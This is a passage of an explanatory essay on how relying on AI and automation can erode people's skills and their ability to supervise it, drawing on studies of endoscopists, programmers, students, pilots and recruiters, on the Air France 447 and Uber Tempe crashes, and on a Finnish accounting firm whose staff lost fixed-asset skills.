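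Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, since Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen's team tested doctors who had stopped using it. That would reconcile the two results. But nobody measured how the Norwegian doctors performed without AI during the middle phase, so their unaided performance may never have declined.

The flat result for the inexperienced doctors could also conceal some harm, because their third phase came on average 17 months after their first, and people at that stage of a career would normally be improving. The data are also limited, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The evidence on the experienced doctors is firmer. Their results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but not a smaller one, and the comparison is only rough because the measures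 differ.

### Learning with an assistant

All of the Polish and Japanese endoscopists had learned to find polyps before AI could help them. Never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place, is a different risk, and the best evidence on it comes mostly from outside medicine.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports an encouraging result from Kraków. The study compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies each did after training, all without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The researchers think the tool's frequent alerts taught trainees to inspect the bowel more carefully. But with only three doctors in each group, one unusually thorough doctor could produce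 much of the difference, however many patients the study included.

Programmers who could use AI while working with an unfamiliar code library did worse on a later quiz about it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote code regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

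The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. This is about 15% of the available marks, though the paper's reported figure is 17%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people), which is large for half an hour's work. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent several minutes writing their questions. But everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people working without AI ran out of time.

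The quiz tested knowledge and unaided performance, but some questions came close to testing supervision by asking participants to find and explain errors in code. The gap between the groups was widest on these questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since participants working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The gap was smallest on questions about reading code, which both groups had done a lot of. The breakdown by question type was not part of the original plan, so this result needs further testing.

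Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code, or who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their work, averaged less than 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code, or who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions were also faster than every other group except the four who delegated everything. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to work, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked for explanations and would have scored well anyway.

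Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had coded for at least seven years. Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so even experienced programmers evidently learned less of the new skill when they used AI. The AI assistant was a chatbot rather than a coding agent, and Shen and Tamkin expect people would learn even less with an agent.

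A larger experiment did randomly assign how students used AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a Turkish high school. They came from about fifty classrooms and had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another had a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had a version that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

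KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test that everyone took without it. Students with a guided AI tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI.

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the students without AI last, although they tied for first on the test. Even the harmless version of the tool hugely improved practice scores, and the teacher could not have learned from that improvement what the students could do by themselves. This is much closer than the Polish study to the argument that good routine results can conceal a lack of skill, although the students were learning mathematics, not supervising anyone's work.

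### Flying by hand and knowing where you are

Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer than almost anyone else, and many rarely fly by hand except around take-off and landing. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

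The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. Without a map display, some lost track of where the aircraft was. Others struggled to decide which navigation step came next or to recognise that an instrument had failed.

Most of this was unaided performance, but recognising a failed instrument is part of supervision, and pilots had trouble with it. Bainbridge expected operators to lose their fine physical control, but these pilots had mostly kept theirs. The evidence on hand-flying is mixed, however. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy use of automation has diminished pilots' manual skills.

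Casner's team had no record of how the pilots performed earlier in their careers, so some may never have been good at keeping track of their position without a map. But pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that keeping these skills may depend on staying mentally involved in what the automation is doing. If so, two pilots with the same number of hours on autopilot could end up with quite different abilities. Mind-wandering is also a matter of attention, though, so it is hard to say how much of the problem was lost skill.

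### Lost skill or withdrawn effort

An experiment with recruiters shows that people can supervise badly without having lost any skill. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) predates today's AI systems, and its algorithm only recommended job applicants, but its design is still useful. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs. He gave some of them the algorithm's recommendations and randomly varied how accurate these were.

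Recruiters with the better algorithm assessed the applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on the CVs and were more likely to accept whatever the algorithm recommended. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

This experiment measured both supervision and effort. The recruiters had a machine's advice in front of them and had to judge it. One assignment is too short for them to forget how to read a CV. Those with the better algorithm had stopped trying as hard, and would presumably have done better if given a reason to look closely.

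Most studies of unaided performance can't easily separate effort from skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online, that made some progress by letting participants give up. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem and weren't penalised for wrong answers, so skipping was a rough measure of unwillingness to try.

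The people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. But these figures exaggerate the effect, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI group could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only six of 191 from the group with it, so the group without AI lost many of its weakest members.

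The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% (0.20 standard deviations), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap of 76% against 89% (0.42 standard deviations), and people who had used AI skipped more questions.

In the second experiment, the AI group attempted about 90% of the final problems and solved 71%, so it got roughly 79% of its attempts right. The other group attempted 93% and solved 77%, so it got roughly 83% of its attempts right. Skipping therefore explains only part of the gap. The rest isn't necessarily a difference in skill, because people can also try half-heartedly without pressing the skip button.

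The lower scores of people who had used AI in Liu and colleagues' experiments almost certainly don't reflect skill decay, because the sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour and adults don't forget how to do fractions in that time. The people working alone had just done eleven or more problems themselves and seen the correct answer whenever they made a mistake, while many of those with AI had skipped that practice by copying. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had it. All of these groups had performed similarly at the start, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may not be due to how they used it. Everyone was tested immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the difference would have lasted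 until the next day.

The Polish endoscopists may also have made less effort. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused, and feel less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an eye-tracking study in which people looked around the image less when AI was helping them find polyps. In another experiment they cite, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps with a box, they might have kept waiting when they worked without AI.

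Doctors could quickly recover lost effort of this kind, which would fit the Norwegian results, but the loss would still have mattered to the patients whose adenomas they missed. The researchers could have learned more by showing the same doctors recorded colonoscopies with known polyps and letting them take as long as they liked. Doctors who found those polyps would probably still have had the skill.

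### Which skills, which people and which uses

When people let the machine produce the answer, there is much better evidence that they fail to develop a new skill than that they lose one they already have. Shen and Tamkin's programmers and the Turkish students both learned less in randomised experiments, the students over several lessons.

The evidence for a decline is weaker among people who already have the skill. Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas without AI, but Japanese endoscopists did not over a much longer period, and Norwegian endoscopists did no worse after the tool was removed. One reason may be that a polyp detector leaves most of the work to the doctor, who still steers the camera, looks at the whole bowel and decides what to remove, and so gets some practice even when the AI is on. A programmer who asks for a finished solution gets almost no practice. The dosimetrists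 who told Ehsan and colleagues that they had become slower at planning by hand got an intermediate amount, since their tool drafted a complete plan for them to adjust.

The skills most at risk seem to be the ones a supervisor needs most. Programmers who had used AI were furthest behind in finding errors, and pilots who could still control an aircraft had trouble recognising a failed instrument. Both findings come from small studies, and neither shows the same people getting worse over time. Together, they suggest that testing whether someone can still do the routine task might miss a more important loss, that of the ability to notice when something is wrong.

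Experience offers less protection than one might expect. The Polish endoscopists had decades of experience, most of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had years, and Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters were the quickest to stop checking. Experience does help if the problem is only a lack of effort, because someone who learned the task before the machine arrived can fall back on what they learned.

How people use the tool probably matters more. The Turkish experiment is the best evidence, because the researchers decided which students got hints and which got answers. The students who got hints learned as much as those without AI. An organisation that hires beginners to approve an AI system's finished work has more reason to worry than one whose experienced staff still do part of the job themselves.

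## Why the decline shows mainly in rare cases

The fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists could be measured with about 650 colonoscopies because adenomas are common. The third step of the argument is that supervisors of automation usually need their skill only in rare cases. If so, that skill can fall a long way before they make enough mistakes for the organisation to notice.

### Six serious errors a year

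Suppose a company's software processes 60,000 items a year and makes one serious error in every 10,000, or six a year. Supervisors who catch 90% of these errors let through an average of 0.6 a year, or three every five years. If their catch rate falls to 60%, the average rises to 2.4 a year, four times as many.

Those are averages, and the number in any one year depends on luck. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when rare events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly k escaped errors is:

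λᵏ × exp(−λ) / k!

Here k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and the chance of no escapes is exp(−λ). Before the decline, that chance was 86% per quarter. In the first quarter after the decline, the average is 0.6 escapes, so the chance of none is exp(−0.6), or 55%. The company is therefore more likely than not to have no escapes that quarter, even though its supervisors have become four times as likely to miss a serious error.

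A full year helps, but not as much as a manager might hope.

| Serious errors that escape in a year | Chance if supervisors catch 90% | Chance if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 9% |
| One | 33% | 22% |
| Two | 10% | 26% |
| Three or more | 2% | 43% |

A single escape could happen at either catch rate, but it is more likely if the supervisors are still catching 90%, so a manager who sees one has slight evidence that nothing is wrong. If the company investigated only after three escapes in a year, it would rarely investigate good supervisors, but it would have a 57% chance of overlooking bad ones in any given year.

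Waiting longer makes the count more reliable. Over four years, supervisors who catch 90% of serious errors have a 4% chance of letting through six or more, while those who catch 60% have a 92% chance. But the company gets this evidence only after the weaker supervisors have let through an average of 9.6 serious errors, compared with 2.4 for the stronger ones.

These figures also depend on the company hearing about every missed error and on the errors being independent. But one outdated tax rule can produce dozens of errors in a week after several years with none. A manager can conclude even less from a clean record if errors arrive in batches.

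### Why rare errors are harder to catch

If ten people share the 60,000 items, each meets a serious error about once every twenty months. The next one may be of a kind that none of them has seen, in which case a checklist compiled from past mistakes won't include it. People are also slow to retrieve knowledge they seldom use, as Bainbridge pointed out.

They may also have very little time. An accountant can put a strange invoice aside until a colleague is free, but a pilot whose autopilot has disconnected has to fly the aircraft while working out what went wrong.

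Finally, the same failure can reach many supervisors at once. If a faulty update arrives overnight, all ten supervisors on a team face the problem the next morning, and the one expert they would normally ask can't help everyone at once. Ten supervisors offer little protection if they all learned the job from the same software and have the same gap in their knowledge.

People also miss things simply because those things seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a visual target. They missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that other experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and that drivers are less likely to notice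 road hazards when hazards are rare.

The number of misses in Wolfe's experiment rose about as steeply as in the example of the 60,000 items, but nobody had lost any skill. People who could find a common target did not forget what it looked like when it became rare. A lapse in attention is a likelier explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

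Telling people to be careful is unlikely to be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms, so the searchers may have become more willing to report a target without getting better at recognising one.

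Because of the rare-target effect, the catch rate can depend on the machine error rate, although the escaped-error formula treats the two as independent. If better software makes errors rarer, supervisors may catch a smaller share of them even though they know as much as ever. A company that finds a low catch rate on rare errors therefore can't assume that its staff have lost skill. It also can't assume that people who find most of the planted errors in a test, where errors are frequent, would do as well in their normal work.

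### When the automation itself fails

Sometimes the rare case is a breakdown of the automation that people rely on. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends the idea that with more automation, people do better and have less work while it functions, but cope worse when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

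A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Software with a low degree of automation might gather and sort information, while software with a high degree might choose what to do and do it. Routine performance improved with more automation in 12 of the 16 experiments that measured it. Nine experiments measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down, and in five of them people did worse if they had been using more automation.

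The damage seemed greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Few experiments tested this, but it fits the contrast between the endoscopists and the programmers who asked for finished solutions.

These results support the third step more than the second. Anyone who watched only the routine trials would have seen no sign of trouble and preferred the highest degree of automation. But most participants were students in laboratory experiments, who had no long-practised skill to lose. Onnasch's team mainly blames a loss of situation awareness, meaning that participants no longer knew what the system was doing at that moment.

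The use of students is also one reason to doubt that the effect matters at work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it on expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. At some point a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled this no worse than the others and did better on a measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to people who design complex systems. In an earlier exchange, they had questioned whether anyone could use experimental data to predict how people would perform with a reasonably complex system.

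In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve failed, but the computer support kept working, and they would expect it to help people deal with the fault. A proper test would have switched the support off or made it recommend a wrong step. They also point out that the study didn't measure routine performance, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The awareness measure covered which readings operators thought were important, but not whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

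The objection about the valve is a good one and limits what the simulator study can show about supervising automation. However, pointing out flaws in that study doesn't supply the missing evidence from professionals doing realistic work, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open. The exchange does suggest that an organisation planning for failures could usefully distinguish equipment faults from software faults, because staff who cope well with a broken valve while the software is helping them may not cope when the software itself fails.

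### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator, ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer made sense, and the two copilots had to fly by hand. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier.

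The original fault was brief, and the two main speed readings were valid again by 2:10:46. BEA simulated the flight from 2:10:00 to 2:10:54 and found that if the pilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left while its pitch and altitude changed only a little. But he raised the nose and the aircraft climbed. At 2:10:51 a warning sounded that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The crew never recognised the stall, even after the captain came back, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the fault began.

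The pilots' files would not have worried anyone. The copilots had 6,547 and 2,936 flying hours, and both had completed the airline's recent checks. Each had also done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. But this is the only such exercise the BEA lists for either of them, and the courses that first qualified them to fly an Airbus for the airline had not included it.

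Flight recordings from other crews would have been more revealing. BEA examined 13 other cases, from five airlines and including four from Air France, in which an Airbus A330 or A340 lost its airspeed readings or showed false ones while cruising. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, and every crew got the autopilot working again. Yet neither the recordings nor the crews' accounts showed that anyone had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews had not identified the problem correctly. A manager who counted only safe outcomes would have rated all 13 crews as successful, although none would have passed a check on whether they had followed the procedure.

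BEA did this analysis after the accident, so it doesn't establish what Air France knew beforehand. But at least one clear precedent occurred more than five years before the accident, in November 2003, when an A330 belonging to the Brazilian airline TAM lost airspeed readings after its probes iced up. Both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the control would go, and the stall warning sounded several times. The altitude varied by less than 600 feet, so an outcome measure would have recorded very little.

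The pilots of flight 447 mainly lacked skill, both in handling the aircraft and in diagnosing the problem. The voice recorder gave no sign that they were drowsy. It is hard to say whether they had lost these skills or never properly learned them, because BEA had no earlier measurement of how they dealt with a surprise like this. The 13 other cases suggest a gap in the industry's pilot training, since it would be odd for every crew to have forgotten the same procedure.

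The aircraft's design made the pilots' task harder. The stall warning stopped whenever the aircraft's angle to the airflow was so extreme that the computers rejected the readings, and twice it came back as the pilot raised the nose. The guidance bars on the pilots' displays also disappeared and reappeared several times, and for about ten seconds they were in a mode set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. In reports from 17 similar events, many pilots said they had noticed the stall warning but tended to think it was inconsistent with the situation.

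### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

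The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and discarded the record of where she had been each time the classification changed. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent, then delayed braking for a second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid false alarms and let the operator take over.

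The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact.

Until then, everything Uber routinely recorded about her looked good. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and nobody had ever reprimanded her. A few months earlier, Uber had given her a performance reward based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which it could judge without checking whether she watched the road. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. They had been in 37 crashes and incidents in about eighteen months, but in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car.

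Uber could check how well its operators supervised the cars, because a camera inside each car filmed them. Supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Even these occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash. On her previous loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

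Uber had also removed a safeguard. Each car had originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on the system. In the autumn of 2017 the company gave both jobs to one person. By a simple measure of output this was an improvement, since the same number of staff could test more cars. But it also meant that the operator no longer had a colleague in the car who might have noticed the phone.

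This was a failure of attention and design. The NTSB ruled out the operator's licence, experience and knowledge of the system as factors. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It attributed her distraction to complacency and noted that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. That agrees with the research on rare targets, although streaming a show throughout a trip is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander.

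Better design could have saved the woman's life even with an inattentive operator. The Volvo that Uber had converted came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it to prevent interference between the two sets of radar. Volvo simulated 20 ways the woman might have crossed the road and found that the emergency braking would have avoided a collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

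The crash is therefore not a case of lost skill, and a driving test would not have predicted it. It belongs with the third step because, after 73 uneventful trips, Uber had no reason to check how she was supervising the car.

### Too few accidents to learn from

René Amalberti, a French safety researcher, argued in *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001) that very safe systems run out of incidents from which people could learn how to prevent the next accident. In a less safe system, the same faults recur, so people can find them in incident reports and fix them. After that, the remaining accidents tend to come from unusual combinations of minor faults, none of which would have looked serious in a report.

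The numbers are even less helpful here than in the example of the 60,000 items. An airline that makes 100,000 flights a year, with an average of one accident per million flights, has a 61% chance of getting through five years without an accident. If its risk doubled, it would still have a 37% chance.

Both crashes support Amalberti's argument, but they also suggest that an organisation can learn about weaknesses in supervision by looking at how people work when nothing has gone wrong. The weaknesses that contributed to the crashes were much more common than accidents. Uber's occasional checks found operators on their phones, and none of the 13 other crews BEA studied showed any sign of following the right procedure.

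An organisation can also combine its records with those of others. A single company with six serious errors a year can't easily tell a 90% catch rate from a 60% one. A hundred such companies would together miss about 60 errors a year at the higher rate and 240 at the lower, a difference too large to put down to luck. But if only a few of the companies had the problem, the combined figure wouldn't identify them.

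Amalberti could fairly reply that near misses resembling an accident are easy to pick out afterwards, but beforehand they are mixed in with thousands of other small departures from procedure. Thirteen crews had ignored the unreliable-airspeed procedure without coming to harm, so a reasonable manager might have concluded that the procedure was unnecessary.

### When the loss shows sooner

The third step does not hold everywhere. Suppose the software that processes 5,000 items a month also makes a small error in 1% of them, or 50 a month. If the supervisors go from catching 90% of these errors to catching 60%, the number they miss rises from about five a month to about 20. The chance of a month with five or fewer missed errors would then be below one in 10,000. If customers report such errors, the company would notice the increase within weeks.

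If small errors and serious ones require different skills to catch, a supervisor's record on small errors doesn't show whether she can catch serious ones. She may still catch misplaced decimal points long after she has lost the ability to recognise an outdated tax rule, and her good record on decimal points could make her manager overconfident in her supervision.

A change in the work can also reveal the loss, as happened when the invoice company began dealing with foreign suppliers. A new law or an unfamiliar type of customer could have the same effect. But the company might easily blame the suppliers, since the trouble began when they arrived.

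An outage shows the decline sooner and more clearly. If the software is down for a day, everybody has to do the work by hand at once, and the organisation finds out within hours how much slower they have become. It learns less about whether they would have noticed the software making a mistake, because there is no output to check. A short outage may not reveal much if staff can leave difficult items until the system comes back. They cannot do this when the organisation removes the software for good, as the accounting firm in Northern Europe did.

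## An accounting firm that lost a skill without noticing

The accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied removed its software in 2015, after seven years of use. Its managers expected the accountants to do the work themselves again, but they no longer could. The researchers discovered this by accident in November 2016, when they were interviewing staff about automation in general and three experienced accountants said they were struggling.

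The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and did accounting for other companies. Some of its clients were energy producers with large, complicated fixed assets.

### Seven years of good reports

An earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), places it in Finland, where this kind of accounting is laborious. Suppose that one year a company writes €30,000 off a machine in its books but deducts only €20,000 for tax. It can deduct the other €10,000 later, and reports the balance on a separate Finnish Tax Administration form, *12A Specification of unused tax depreciation*. Someone has to track that €10,000 and similar balances for every other asset. The accounting firm Azets warns in its guide *Company tax return in Finland* that depreciation errors are common and may come to light only in later years.

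Until 2008 the firm's accountants did much of the fixed-asset accounting by hand. That year the firm bought a new accounting system and added a specialised program for fixed assets. The team leader in charge of the change, whom the researchers call John, knew the work well and was delighted that software could do it.

The program made almost no errors. The tax office had often asked the accountants about mistakes and unclear items, but these questions nearly stopped. When one did come, the program had usually prepared an answer, and one accountant remembered just copying it into her reply. Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about the reports, so the firm had good reason to be pleased. But the accountants now rarely got the questions that used to show them where they had gone wrong.

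The accountants gradually stopped following what the program did with their figures. They saw little point in keeping up with tax law, because the vendor updated the program whenever the law changed. They also began to file its reports without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. Sue, who had been at the firm since about 2001, said there had been no danger because the program worked. For seven years she was right, and checking would have found very little.

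### Why the safeguards failed

The firm had considered the risk. The program could show how it had handled any item and export a spreadsheet explaining a calculation. Sue found these explanations clear and logical, but she and her colleagues rarely opened them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the explanations even encouraged reliance on the program, because the accountants knew they could look something up if they needed to.

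The firm also appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others what had changed. These courses were optional for everyone else. Another accountant, Amy, often stopped listening during the internal sessions because the program would apply the new rules whether or not she understood them.

Relying on a key user made the firm look more competent than it was. Colleagues with a difficult question could ask the key user and carry on, so a team with one expert produced the same reports as a team of experts. John said that concentrating the knowledge in one person had not seemed a major problem, because the team mainly cared about getting the accounts right.

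The firm had given the accountants plenty of chances to learn, but no task that required them to use what they learned. Nobody assessed their skills, so the firm could not tell that the training had failed.

### What happened when the software went

In 2015 senior managers decided to move all the firm's accounting onto one central system. They did not realise how much of the fixed-asset work the old program did, or how much the accountants relied on it. The new system had no equivalent functions, so the accountants had to use Excel. Rinta-Kahila told iTnews' *AI and skillsets* that the firm expected a fixed-asset accountant to be able to manage without the program. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

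During planning, the accountants couldn't say which functions the new system needed, because they didn't know everything the old one did. In 2018 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported that the firm had left out what people called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated depreciation differences to clients' assets.

Nobody at the firm made these entries by hand, because nobody knew they were necessary. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. The accountants could not trace the cause, so the firm had to hire consultants from the company whose software it had removed. The consultants reconstructed the differences in a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

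Outsiders had noticed the problem, worked out why it had happened and corrected it. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, was surprised by how little her staff knew. When she asked one employee where some figures in a tax report came from, the employee said they came from the program's report.

The accountants asked for automatic fixed-asset functions in the new system, but the managers initially refused because they thought the accountants should know how to do this work themselves. The accountants looked up old client records in the program's offline version and tried to work out how it had reached its figures. They also studied its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm held workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals.

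By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, though Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not report a full recovery. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive work again. It also told team leaders to stop settling every question themselves, so that the rest of the team would have to know the answers. Even this partial recovery depended on luck, because the accountants could still consult the old program's records and the vendor was willing to help.

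### The individual and organisational loops

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with two feedback loops, in which the effects of relying on automation lead people to rely on it more. They start from a general pattern in which a quick remedy relieves a symptom and makes people less likely to pursue a lasting one. For example, someone who drinks coffee to get through the day may put off dealing with their lack of sleep. At the firm, the symptom was tedious, difficult fixed-asset accounting. The accountants could make it easier by practising until they were good at it, or by leaving it to the program.

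In the individual loop, an accountant relies on the program, runs into no problems and becomes complacent. She then pays less attention to the calculations, the law and the finished reports, so her skill declines. Doing the work by hand becomes harder, which gives her another reason to rely on the program.

In the organisational loop, the program frees the accountants for other work, so the firm gets more done with the same staff. Managers could interrupt the individual loop by requiring practice, but they see the benefit and no sign of harm, so they do not insist on it. The accountants practise less as a result, and the individual loop speeds up. The researchers add that outside pressure, such as the professional standards hospitals have to meet, can force an organisation to maintain skills even when its managers are complacent.

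The researchers inferred this account from what the accountants said in interviews and did not measure how strongly each step led to the next. They later showed the model to four people at two other accounting companies, who recognised the problem and found the explanation useful. This makes the loops plausible elsewhere but doesn't show that either company had lost any skill.

### How strong the evidence is

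The study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at the firm. Only four had experienced the loss of skill themselves. They mostly described the past, and the last interviews took place in 2020, twelve years after the firm bought the program. Early on, the researchers avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee raised it. But their questions for the final round included why the program had reduced the accountants' ability to handle complex cases, which assumes that it had.

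The published accounts also disagree on some details. According to the 2018 paper, the program was in use from 2005 instead of 2008, and the missing entries went back two years. These differences don't change the main story, but they make it hard to say how quickly the skill declined or how long the errors went unnoticed.

Nobody tested the accountants before the firm started using the program or after it stopped. One accountant had not done this work before then, so some of what the firm called lost skill had never been learned ("never-skilling"). The evidence of forgetting therefore comes from only two or three accountants.

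A badly planned change of software could explain part of the trouble. Even a skilled accountant might miss a step that a program had always done for her if nobody told her the program had stopped doing it. But she could probably have found the cause once the balance sheets stopped matching, and these accountants could not. The key user might have found it too, so that person's resignation also contributed to the firm's difficulties.

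More importantly, the case is only indirect evidence about supervision, because the accountants' known failures came when they were working without the program. The study describes no occasion when the program was wrong and they missed it. They had stopped checking its reports and did not understand its calculations, so they would probably have missed an error, but the program made too few errors to test this. The program also followed fixed rules, whereas a less reliable AI system might keep its users more alert, or make mistakes that are harder to recognise.

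The case is good evidence that an organisation can lose a skill, fail to notice for years, and discover the loss when it removes the machine. It cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers chose this firm after learning that something had gone wrong there.

### What a manager could have measured in 2012

By 2012 the program had been running for four years. A manager looking at the time saved, the errors in filed reports or the questions from the tax office would have found nothing wrong.

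The program's reliability would have made it unusually easy to test the accountants' skills directly. The manager could have chosen a few clients whose reports were already complete, given the accountants the original records and asked them to work out the figures in Excel. The manager could then have checked their answers against the filed reports, allowing for occasional errors by the program. Testing the key user separately would have shown how much the team depended on that person.

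The results would have shown whether the accountants could do the work in 2012, which the managers needed to know before they removed the program three years later. Finding out whether anyone had got worse would also have required a test from 2008.

Asking Carol's question would have taken even less effort. An accountant who could say only that a figure came from the report had lost track of how the program produced it, or had never known. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest looking for similar warning signs by finding out whether people understand the steps, keep their knowledge current and check the results. Such signs can mislead, since an expert might skip a training session because she already knows the material. But a manager in 2012 who found that only the key user attended outside courses and nobody ever corrected a report would have had good reason to run the Excel test.

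Larger firms have made a similar omission more recently. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published its *Thematic Review* (2025) of the automated tools that audit firms use to assess risks and gather evidence. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that the regulator found the firms did no formal monitoring to quantify the tools' effect on audit quality. KPMG's UK head of audit quality called that effect "a subjective matter" and said the firm carefully monitored how widely its staff had adopted the tools, a measure on which the Finnish firm would have scored very well in 2012.

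### Whether the firm should have kept the software

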